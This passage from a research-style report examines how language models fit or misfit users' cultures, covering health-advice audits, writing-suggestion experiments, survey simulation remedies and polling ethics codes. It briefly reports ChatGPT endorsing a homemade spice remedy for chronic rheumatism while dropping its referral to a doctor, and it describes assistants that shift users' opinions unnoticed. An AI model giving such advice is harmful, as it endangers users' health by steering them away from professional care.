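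The size of the rise is uncertain too. The second set of instructions told Gemini to look for vulnerabilities in the profile and let it score a reply one point lower for a highly vulnerable user, or one point higher for a user with strong resources. The researchers answer that the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also worsened, though their scales had not changed. That helps, but Gemini gave those ratings after looking for vulnerabilities. A better control would show Gemini a different user's profile, much as Wang gave survey participants the wrong country. If a stranger's profile raised the high-risk share nearly as much, most of the rise would come from the instructions.

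Some of these failures may have occurred because ChatGPT did not have access to the earlier conversations when it replied. Also, between 46% and 64% of the conversations were about the user's own health, but some of the others were about a child or another dependent, whom the user's profile may not fit.

No doctor graded the replies. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, most often wrong or harmful advice or a failure to refer the user to a professional. This supports the high-risk ratings but doesn't show how many dangerous replies Gemini missed.

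The study also did not observe what happened to users after their conversations. In one conversation, ChatGPT endorsed trying a homemade spice mix for 8 to 12 weeks to treat chronic rheumatism, and dropped its earlier advice to see a doctor. The user may have followed this advice and got worse, or may have seen a doctor anyway.

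## What AI writing suggestions did to Indian and American users

Most research on cultural misfit, including the ten-country audit and the study of real health conversations, examines what models write, not what people then do. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) measured an effect on people in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They had Indians and Americans write short texts with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concluded that the suggestions made Indians write more like Americans and saved Indians less effort than they saved Americans. GPT-4o is now out of date, so the finding that matters is how people responded to it. The evidence that the two groups' writing converged is fairly good, but the evidence that Indians gained less is poor.

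### Four short texts

The 60 Indian and 58 American participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each had lived in only one country. They wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave, which the researchers included to bring out less visible values, such as how to address a superior.

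The study randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with AI suggestions, while the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without them. Whenever a writer in the AI group paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing.

GPT-4o favoured Western content by default, though the researchers had not told it to. It always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer typed something recognisably Indian.

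### Acceptance and speed

Indians accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in each text, compared with 19% for Americans. The rate across all 12,015 suggestions was only 12.3%, because people who typed most of a text themselves saw many suggestions and accepted few. Participants dismissed most of the rejected suggestions within half a second by continuing to type, perhaps without reading them. The share of the finished text that came from GPT-4o is a more informative measure, and it was 53% for Indians and 42% for Americans.

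AI cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%). The difference between these savings was not statistically significant, so the plain figures give no sign that Americans gained more. That claim depends on a different measure:

productivity per suggestion = words written per second / number of suggestions accepted

Americans scored higher on this measure, but at the same writing speed, people who accept more suggestions get lower scores. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, one who accepts two suggestions scores 0.2 and one who accepts four scores 0.1. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they could score lower even if AI helped both groups equally.

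Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often than Americans, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4%. They tested significance by treating 100 random resamples of the data as 100 new observations. With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

### Towards America, or towards GPT-4o?

To test whether AI made the two groups' writing more alike, the researchers used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They compared each Indian text with each American text on the same topic using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.48 when both groups wrote without AI and 0.54 when both used it.

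*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) warns that a change in length can look like a change in content on this kind of measure. That probably did not happen here, because all four groups wrote texts of similar length. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and rated none with this design and type of embedding as at risk.

A second test used a simple statistical model to predict each writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of texts written alone and 83.5% of texts written with AI. For the leave emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group. The emails don't mention festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have changed something subtler, though this result comes from only 118 emails.

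These results show that the two groups' writing became more alike, but not that Indians moved towards Americans. Similarity also rose within each group, as would be expected when everyone takes phrases from the same source. In the emails, GPT-4o's most common suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are standard office English and not particularly American.

To find out which group's writing moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who used AI with Americans who wrote alone, and Americans who used AI with Indians who wrote alone. Similarity rose in both cases, by 0.22 standard deviations when the Indians used AI and 0.12 when the Americans did. This fits a pull towards American style, but Indians also used more AI text, which would have changed their writing more anyway. Vocabulary provides better evidence. Indians who wrote alone repeated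 words more than Americans did, and with AI the difference disappeared because the Indians' writing changed and the Americans' did not. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

### A festival without its goddess

One Indian who wrote without AI about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who used AI, wrote about sweets, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second description leaves out the festival's religious meaning, and much of it would fit Christmas.

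These are two different people, so nobody can know whether the second would have mentioned the goddess without AI. AI didn't always remove such details. One participant who used AI to write about Ugadi, a South Indian new year festival, still described prayers at home and a special dish offered to the gods.

There is less evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about. Indians named sushi as their favourite food in none of the 24 texts they wrote alone and in three of the 36 they wrote with AI. Christmas was about equally common in both groups. The paper reports that the share choosing an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44% with AI, but its list of names shows that at least 23 of the 36 AI users, or 64%, chose one. The 44% figure seems to come from counting each Indian name once, even when several people chose it.

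A second study also found that Indians relied more on AI suggestions than Americans did. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, gave similar tasks to 149 Indians and Americans, again with GPT-4o. Under ordinary conditions, AI text made up 51% of the Indians' writing and 22% of the Americans'. People who had just seen a chart of the AI's supposed values used less of its text.

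### Emails to a boss in Japan and America

In September 2026, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues published *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, which tested newer models and whole drafts instead of short suggestions. They analysed emails that 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to an imaginary boss in their own language. Each participant wrote three emails: one asking for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one disagreeing with a plan and one refusing a new assignment. Participants wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could request an AI draft and edit it as they liked. One of these drafts was direct and the other indirect.

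The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured indirectness by counting apologies, hedges, polite requests and similar expressions per 100 words. As they had predicted, the Japanese used more of these than the Americans when writing alone. The table shows how much the count changed with each draft:

| | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
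|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each group's style changed most when the draft didn't match it. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they are culturally misaligned, but simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so the change should be roughly:

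change in style ≈ share of text from the draft × (draft's count − writer's usual count)

Suppose someone normally uses 5 such expressions per 100 words and takes 90% of an email from the draft. A draft with 6 would raise their count by 0.9, and a draft with 10 would raise it by 4.5. The second draft has a larger effect only because it is further from their usual style. The Japanese writers kept slightly less of the mismatched draft than of the matching one (87% compared with 90%).

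The study confirms, with newer models, the earlier finding that people keep most of what a model writes, even when it isn't how they would write. It does not confirm that newer models make people's writing more Western, because Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose the most contrasting drafts. The direct drafts all came from English prompts and the indirect ones from Japanese prompts. On average, the models used 10.5 indirect expressions per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English, so a Japanese employee who asks in Japanese would probably get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment.

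The study had no Indian participants, and it included only people who had called up both drafts. This requirement kept 97% of the eligible Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans, some of whom said they distrusted AI or preferred to write in their own words. The American results therefore apply only to people who were willing to use AI.

### From accepted phrases to values

People can accept a suggested phrase without adopting the value it expresses. Someone who leaves "happiness and warmth" in a text about Diwali may still pray to Laxmi as before. Agarwal and colleagues paid participants $2 for four texts, which gave them a good reason to accept any adequate suggestion. In the email study, 49% of Japanese participants said the indirect draft felt more natural and only 19% preferred the direct one, yet they sent the direct one largely unchanged.

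Writing with a biased assistant can also change the opinions people report. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, found the same effect with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the influence. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

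PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that users' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that a shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor measure of influence, since people can use a phrase without agreeing with it and be swayed by one they reject. However, these assistants were deliberately biased on public policy issues, and it remains untested whether a model's ordinary bias on family or duty has a similar effect.

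A model's advice could influence people less than its writing suggestions do, or more. A woman deciding whether to refuse a marriage has far more reason to question what a model tells her than someone paid to describe a festival. But she may be less able to spot a mistake, because she can't know how her relatives will react to a refusal, whereas the Indian participants knew how their families celebrated Diwali. The writing experiments apply most directly if she asks a model to draft the message to her parents. She might then send something blunter than she would have written herself, though neither experiment measured how readers react.

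### What people do after advice

People seem to follow models' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants, in which people discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. 75% of them later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that models changed people's judgements of everyday moral dilemmas as much as human advisers did, even though participants trusted the humans more.

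Adapting to the user doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's advice more persuasive. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations with a chatbot, people were at first less inclined to take advice from personalised versions than from the ordinary one. They then became slightly more likely to take advice from session to session, whichever version they used.

Some effects may outlast the conversation. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave patients a health chatbot, which they could no longer use after their visit to the doctor. Three to six months later, they used outpatient care as much as other patients did, but an effect on their medical tests remained. The chatbot may have changed what patients asked their doctors for, or they may have later used other AI tools. In a trial described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), people who spent four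 days reflecting on their careers with GPT-4o ended up less committed to their plans than people who kept a written journal. They may have become more open-minded or less sure of themselves, and the result doesn't show whether they gave their families' wishes less weight.

None of these studies tested whether the advice fitted the user's culture. The heavy users interviewed in *Beyond Tools* (2025) turned to models mainly to check that their behaviour was socially appropriate, especially when they doubted their own judgement, and they felt less self-conscious than when asking a person. This suggests that such users would struggle to notice when a model has the local norm wrong.

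There is almost no direct evidence that culturally biased advice changes how people live, though the worry is reasonable. No published study appears to have followed people after they received advice that didn't fit their culture. A direct test would randomly give people in one country either a model's usual advice or advice that took local norms into account, then ask months later what they had done, how their families had reacted and whether they regretted it.

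## Ways to correct the gap

Such a trial would need a model whose advice fits local norms, just as a pollster needs one whose simulated answers match the local public's. The available remedies range from adding a sentence to the prompt to running a new survey of real people, and most of them help only the pollster.

### Naming the country

The easiest remedy is to name the country in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compares three ways of doing this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 WVS questions in 13 country-language pairs, such as Jordan in Arabic or Canada in French. The prompt can describe the user ("I am from Jordan"), give the model a persona ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), or request a forecast ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?").

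Each model gave one answer per question, setting and prompt. The researchers measured the gap between that answer and the distribution of real people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

gain = gap for the model's plain English answer − gap for its answer to the new prompt

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
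| User's country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Persona | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Forecast | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

The initial gaps were between 0.31 and 0.37, so asking for a forecast removed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap, while giving it a persona removed about a tenth. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided public. If 60% say yes and 40% say no, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.4.

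Asking for a forecast gave the best results for three of the four models, and the choice of prompt made almost no difference for Claude. Gemini's slight lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions. Anyone simulating a public still has good reason to ask for a forecast instead of role-play, since only the prompt has to change.

The gains were largest in countries where public opinion differs most from the models' usual answers, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. By subject, they were largest on religion. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4's forecasts improved by only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's got worse. The models seem to contain a rough picture of each country, which helps with large differences but not with small ones.

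Trust in institutions was the clearest failure. GPT-5.4 put trust in India much too high and missed the unusually high trust in China. In Wang's European test, by contrast, small models ranked countries most accurately on trust in the police and parliament. The tests differ in many ways, but a deployer evidently can't assume that a prompt that works for a topic in Europe will work for the same topic in Asia.

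Models built for a particular region did no better than general models. On the Arabic questions, the forecasts of Jais, an Arabic-centred model, moved away from the real answers by 0.022, while those of the four general models moved closer by 0.036 to 0.121. Airavata, a Hindi model, roughly matched Claude on India but was well behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Both regional models are much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison doesn't show that regional training is useless.

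For every model, describing the user's country helped less than assigning a persona or asking for a forecast. It isn't obvious that the description should help, because the model is still asked for its own view, and a model that changes its opinion to suit the user's nationality may only be flattering the user. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this.

### Personas made from values

A persona built from age, education and income leaves the model to guess the person's values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) stated the values directly. They took WVS participants' answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Ten such sentences make a persona. The model being tested then gives a probability for every option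 on a new question, and these probabilities are averaged over many personas to estimate the country's answers.

A model told that someone disapproves of homosexuality tends to answer as if that person were conservative about everything else too. Sentences worded to discourage such inferences gave more accurate results than sentences that simply stated the view.

The researchers tested twelve models on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries, nine of which are at the edges of the cultural map, such as Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. Value personas produced smaller errors than country prompts or demographic personas in most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference, which suggests that the ten answers already provided much of the same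 information.

The result is less impressive because some of the test questions are close to the ten used for the personas. For example, a persona who says how important God is to them is then asked how important religion is. This overlap can't explain all of the gains, since they extended to most questions. The study also compared its method only with other prompts. A regression trained on the same ten answers, or Wang's average of neighbouring countries, might have done as well without a language model.

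Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied too little. The usual fix is to raise the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over the options, but this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. If a model puts nearly all its probability on 4 out of 5, for instance, spreading it out moves more of it to the lower options than to the single higher one. Abels and colleagues added a second term to cancel the shift:

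new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × value of option k)

T is the temperature, and β is the number that restores the original average. Abels and colleagues chose T using the other questions in the survey, and the spread then came much closer to that of real answers. The correction does not fix any error in the average, and they do not claim to predict individuals.

The method also needs a survey from the country being studied, since it builds the personas from real participants' answers. It can estimate answers to questions that the survey left out, but only if people in that country have already been asked the ten questions.

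### A panel of four personas

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, use far fewer personas. Their system, DISCA, uses four per country, based on WVS data: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one for the country as a whole. It measures how strongly the model prefers option A or B under each persona and moves the model's decision towards the average of these preferences.

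The idea behind the title is that the system should move less when the personas disagree. If their preferences scatter at random around the country's true one, the best fraction of the move to make is

γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

Here Δ is the move that would be exactly right, τ² is the variance between personas, and N is the number of personas. With Δ = 1, τ² = 4 and four personas, the system should go half the way. Nobody knows Δ in practice, so DISCA instead goes to the personas' average, searches twice for a small further improvement that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps that improvement only to the extent that the two searches agree.

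The main test used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and compared the models' choices with those of millions of people. Across 20 countries, DISCA reduced the distance from human preferences by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest.

Disagreement between personas contributed little to the gain. When the researchers removed the further improvement step, the results got very slightly better for all seven models. Most of the gain came from the personas' average and from a running average of the system's earlier decisions for the same country, and the running average dominated by the end of the test. It mixes dilemmas about age, sex, species and numbers of lives, so it makes decisions less extreme in general. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards less extreme decisions.

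A test with personas from the wrong country raises further doubt about how much of the gain is cultural. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, DISCA reduced the distance by 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the baseline. When the personas came from a random or very different country, that reduction shrank by at most 0.003. The loss was larger for the 14-billion-parameter version, at about 0.02. The smaller model seems to have benefited mostly from consulting several personas and hardly at all from their nationality.

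### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Someone with access to its parameters can instead train it on real survey results, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven open models on 150 WVS questions in 46 countries, with the aim of reproducing the whole distribution of answers. Training minimised

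loss = Σ P(human) × ln [P(human) / P(model)]

with the sum running over the answer options. The loss is 0 when the two distributions match. If the public splits evenly and the model gives one side 99%, the loss is about 1.6, so the training directly penalises flattening.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's average similarity score across the tests rose from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 when its training had included the question but not the country, and about 0.78 when the question was new. On a separate set of Pew surveys, it picked the most common answer 56% to 57% of the time, up from 45% to 47%.

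When the researchers put a random country's name in the prompt, the trained Llama still scored 0.79, so about four fifths of the gain came from learning how people in general spread their answers over a survey scale, not from learning about particular countries. The paper reports an average drop of 16.7% with the wrong country, but its table shows drops of about 2% to 4.5%. All the models, trained or not, also made countries too similar to one another. Cao and colleagues advise against using such simulations in place of surveys for now.

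### Do minorities benefit from the training?

A model that has learned national averages could serve majorities well but minorities badly. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, using Singapore, where the WVS interviewed 2,012 people. They defined 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and trained seven small open models to give each subgroup's most common answer. They trained the models on 50 subgroups, such as Malays or Buddhist women, and tested them on the other 48, which were new combinations such as Malays aged 55 to 64.

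Accuracy on the unfamiliar groups rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points, to about 62%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1 without training. Before training, the models were most accurate for younger people, men, Chinese Singaporeans and Christians. After training, they were still less accurate for many older and minority groups.

The researchers warn that training widened the disparity in the size of the errors. That is true of their measure, which divides the difference between the worst and best groups by the worst group's error. The paper's breakdown by age and ethnicity, averaged over the models, shows what happened:

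| Average error as a share of the answer scale | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Malays aged 55–64 (largest error) | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Group with the smallest error | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Largest error relative to smallest | 1.35 times | 1.48 times |

Errors fell for every group in this breakdown, and the absolute difference between groups shrank a little. The relative difference grew because errors fell by a larger percentage for the groups that already had the smallest errors. Training improved the model for older Malays too, but a client who hears only about the average improvement will overestimate how well the model represents them.

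Part of the remaining difference may come from the survey. It included 306 Chinese people aged 55 to 64 but only 46 Malays of that age, and the most common answer among 46 people could easily be due to chance. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training on the most common answer also teaches the model to ignore everyone in the group who answered differently. Cao and colleagues' method does the opposite. If someone used Tan and colleagues' model to simulate a population, this training would worsen flattening.

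### Correcting the result with real people

All these methods try to make the simulated answers better. A pollster can also accept that they are wrong, measure the error on a small human sample and subtract it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this approach, which statisticians developed for combining cheap predictions with expensive measurements. In its simplest form:

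corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a firm simulates 10,000 citizens of a country and finds 62% support for a new law. It then asks 200 randomly chosen real citizens, and 48% of them support the law. Simulations of the same 200 people show 60% support. The simulation is 12 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate for the country is 62 − 12 = 50%.

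The same sum can be written as 48 + (62 − 60). The 48% comes from the real people, and the simulation adds only the 2 points by which it predicts the country as a whole is more favourable than these 200 people.

This also explains why the precision depends on the 200. The variance of the corrected estimate is

variance = Var(simulated answers) / N + Var(human answer − simulated answer) / n

where N is the number of simulated people and n the number of real ones. Simulating more people makes the first term as small as the firm likes, but has no effect on the second. That term shrinks only if the firm interviews more people or if the simulation gets better at telling individuals apart.

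Without any simulation, a poll of 200 people with 48% support is typically off by about 3.5 points. If the simulated answers were unrelated to the same people's real answers, using them to correct the poll would raise the typical error to about 5 points. The correction reduces the error only if individuals' simulated and real answers correlate above about 0.5. The correlation for Wang's simulated Europeans was far lower.

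Statisticians avoid this loss by giving the simulation a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the human sample)

With λ = 0.3, the firm's estimate would be 48.6%, and with λ = 0 it would be the poll's 48%. If the firm chooses the best weight, the simulation can do little harm, but it may not help much. The formula implies that a correlation of 0.35 between individuals' simulated and real answers would make a poll of 200 people about as informative as a poll of 228.

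Krsteski and colleagues found gains of about this size. They estimated Americans' calorie intake and their answers to two opinion questions, using four small models, four ways of simulating people and 100 real participants. Before correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A crude baseline, which used random answers for the opinion questions and the previous day's food diary for calories, was off by only 24%. With the correction and a well-chosen weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

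The 100 people would have given an unbiased estimate without the simulation, and the method gave the simulated answers an average weight of only 0.05 to 0.30. The simulation's contribution should therefore be measured by the gain in precision over using the 100 people alone, which was 14% at best and 7% on average for the most helpful method. When the simulated answers had full weight, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

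Applying a single correction to everyone can also make the simulation less accurate for some groups. In the calorie data, correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The simulation had been further off for men, so an adjustment based on the whole population overcorrected for women. Avoiding this requires data from enough real people in each group to check the groups separately.

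The study used only American data. To correct a simulation of Nigerians, a firm needs answers from Nigerians, because an error measured in Ohio may differ in size or direction from the error in Lagos. The firm also needs new answers for each new question. These requirements make correction the most expensive remedy here, but it is the only one that gives a pollster a defensible margin of error.

### From a public to a person

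Better national averages would not help the woman whose family is planning her wedding. Correction with human data adjusts a total without changing the individual simulated answers. Value personas and survey-trained models estimate how opinions are distributed in a group, which doesn't show what one member thinks. Survey training also doesn't reliably carry over to conversation. When Tan and colleagues had their trained models explain a view in ordinary prose, another model rated the explanations above GPT-4.1's only about one percentage point more often than before the training.

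An adviser can name the user's country in the prompt, but this is a weak remedy for individuals and risks stereotyping them. In *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) tested ways of using the person's own writing instead. Their dataset, CultureCare, contains 462 Reddit posts by people in distress who identified with Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish culture. Annotators from the same culture marked the cultural cues in each post. In one post, a 17-year-old from Sudan with anger problems explained that stigma ruled out therapy and wondered about taking up boxing.

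Three small open models replied to the posts, at first as ordinary Reddit users. The researchers then tried telling the model to play someone from the poster's culture, giving it guidelines based on a checklist for cross-cultural counselling, giving it the marked cues, and doing all of these together. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for cultural awareness:

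| Instructions to the model | Aya Expanse 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Someone from the same culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Counselling guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Cues from the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All combined | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Role-playing someone from the same culture did not raise the scores for emotional support, while the guidelines and the cues each raised them for every model. Role-play did improve Llama's cultural awareness more than either the guidelines or the cues did, a result missing from the paper's summary. The combination scored highest for all three models, although it did not really improve results for German posters with Qwen or Llama.

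The scores may favour the guidelines, because the researchers drew the guidelines and the criteria for cultural awareness from the same counselling checklist. Human judges provide a better check. Two people from each culture compared the replies, and in all 12 combinations of model and culture, the version they ranked highest for cultural awareness included the marked cues. The panel was small, but its rankings support the main conclusion that giving the model details from the person's own message is more useful than giving it a cultural identity to act out.

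Two psychologists also rated 200 replies and agreed that the models' replies avoided adding to the person's distress in 80% of cases, compared with 28% for the Reddit comments. However, an upvoted comment from a stranger is a low standard for emotional support, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether the replies helped.

One adapted reply to the Sudanese teenager began by explaining that men in Arab cultures "are expected to be stoic", which he presumably already knew. It then suggested talking to a trusted relative or friend. This kind of adaptation is more helpful because it uses what he had said about therapy.

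The largest obstacle to using the method is that it relied on people to mark the cues. A deployed model has to detect them itself, and the models in the health benchmark rarely acted on such cues.

### Guessing a user's culture, or asking

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests both whether models can infer a user's country and whether they use it in their answers. In its dataset, CAPRI, a conversation contains clues to the user's country, and the user then asks a question whose answer depends on it, such as what temperature to set an oven to. Models could work out the country when asked directly but failed to use it when answering the question, so improving their guesses would not be enough to correct the gap.

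The ideal behaviour in CAPRI is to consider every country the user might come from and weight each by its probability. This is sensible for oven temperatures, because if the model chooses Celsius and the user's oven is in Fahrenheit, the user will notice and can ask again.

With values, the model has to infer the user's country and then what this particular person wants. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a user being from a country where 60% of people would want their parents to have a say in a job decision, compared with 30% elsewhere. The chance that this user wants it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 57%. Identifying the country with certainty would raise that only to 60%. Asking the user one question would help far more. A wrong guess about parents is also harder to notice than a wrong oven temperature, because the advice may still sound reasonable.

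Some developers of cultural remedies have reached a similar view. The instructions in *NORMCRAFT* let a model supply relevant norms but forbid it to infer anyone's cultural identity from their name or language. Dao-Sy and colleagues, whose system relies on national personas, write that the system must never infer a person's values from their nationality and should give priority to the user's stated preferences. They also recommend that a system abstain or pass the question to someone else when its personas strongly disagree.

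Asking the user questions also has drawbacks. A person in distress may not want to answer them before getting any help, and "What is your culture?" is intrusive and nearly useless, since the answer is only another label. It is easier to justify questions about the decision itself, such as who else has a say in it, what would happen if the user refused, and what they have already ruled out. The Sudanese teenager had volunteered most of this, so a model that read his post carefully would have needed to ask him little more.

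The user's answer also has to change the advice, but a model may ignore it, as Mistral 7B did with stated preferences in the norms test by Borah and colleagues. CultureCare allowed only one reply to each post, so its models had no chance to ask anything. There still seems to be no direct comparison of a model that asks with one that guesses. Until there is, the main argument for asking is that a person's country or language reveals little about what that person wants.

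## What deployers can tell users and clients

None of these remedies removes all of the error, so deployers (the companies, researchers and public bodies that put a model to use) have to decide what to tell people about the remaining error. A client who buys simulated opinions can study error figures and order another test, but the woman whose family is planning her wedding will not read a technical appendix before she asks for help.

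### What the research codes require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, has the most explicit rules. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, defines respondents as human beings. Under the code, silicon samples and digital twins don't count as participants, and words such as "poll" and "survey" "should not be used to describe data created through artificial intelligence". A firm that sells a "synthetic poll" breaks this rule, whatever it discloses in the small print.

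When researchers release results, to the public or to a private client, they must state whether and how AI generated the sample and how many humans answered. They must also state what else they used AI for and at which steps people checked its output, and acknowledge the limitations of their AI tools.

A client would learn from this that no Bulgarians took part, but not how wrong the Bulgarian figures are. The code doesn't require an error figure for any country or group, and it doesn't explicitly require the name of the model that generated the answers. A firm that doesn't know whether anyone checked the output can comply by saying so.

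In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, the task-force report behind these rules, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) put the model's version, settings, prompts and known biases on a second list of "enhanced" disclosures. They strongly encourage these disclosures and want journals to require them, but don't make them compulsory, partly because pollsters who use someone else's platform often can't get the details. That difficulty is real, but the details can determine the result. In Wang's European test, adding words to the ends of the answer scale doubled the accuracy of the country rankings. The AAPOR code does require the exact wording of questions and answer options, which would show whether the scale had those words.

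A firm could follow the task force's example statement for simulated data without including a comparison with human answers. The example describes 500 synthetic responses meant to represent American adults, reports that researchers reviewed the output, links to earlier validation work, and warns that such data have no margin of error. Readers may also mistake the 500 for a sample size. Elsewhere in the report, Rothschild and colleagues advise against counting AI instances, because they are not independent of one another and their number depends on technical details.

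The ICC/ESOMAR international code (2025), drawn up by the International Chamber of Commerce and a global research association, has less detail on AI but is more relevant to culture. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how far humans oversaw the work. They must also be open about "potential gaps in data sources or population representation" and about "any known, potential or suspected biases". Several studies have found that models are less accurate for poorer countries, so a firm that simulates Nigerians has good reason to suspect a bias and, on a plain reading of the code, must tell the client.

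Some suppliers already warn that accuracy varies by culture. The research technology company Forsta says on its blog that synthetic models represent the United States but "quickly become less accurate as the cultural distance widens". That is candid for a vendor, but a client in Lagos would still need to know how much less accurate the models are there.

For published findings, the ICC/ESOMAR code requires disclosure if AI or synthetic data played "a significant role", though people can disagree about what is significant. More than 60 associations recognise the code. India's market research society adopted the new version in December 2025, according to Marketing Mind's *MRSI Adopts ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code, Tightens Ethics For An AI-driven Insights Industry* (2025).

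In Britain, the Market Research Society (MRS) has so far dealt with AI mainly through advice. Its *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) uses "should" for recommended practices, and its *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) does not list guidance on AI among the binding guidelines. Two MRS officials, Harding and Corney, say in *Research Policy & Standards Webinar* that the society is revising the code and plans to consult members in late 2026 or early 2027.

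The Insights Association, an American trade body, points out in its guidance *Code in Action* that survey participants may not expect a company to build simulated respondents from their data. It advises researchers to explain such uses clearly when they ask for consent. This matters most for digital twins, which can keep answering questions long after the real person has left the study.

### Pew's refusal and a party's private research

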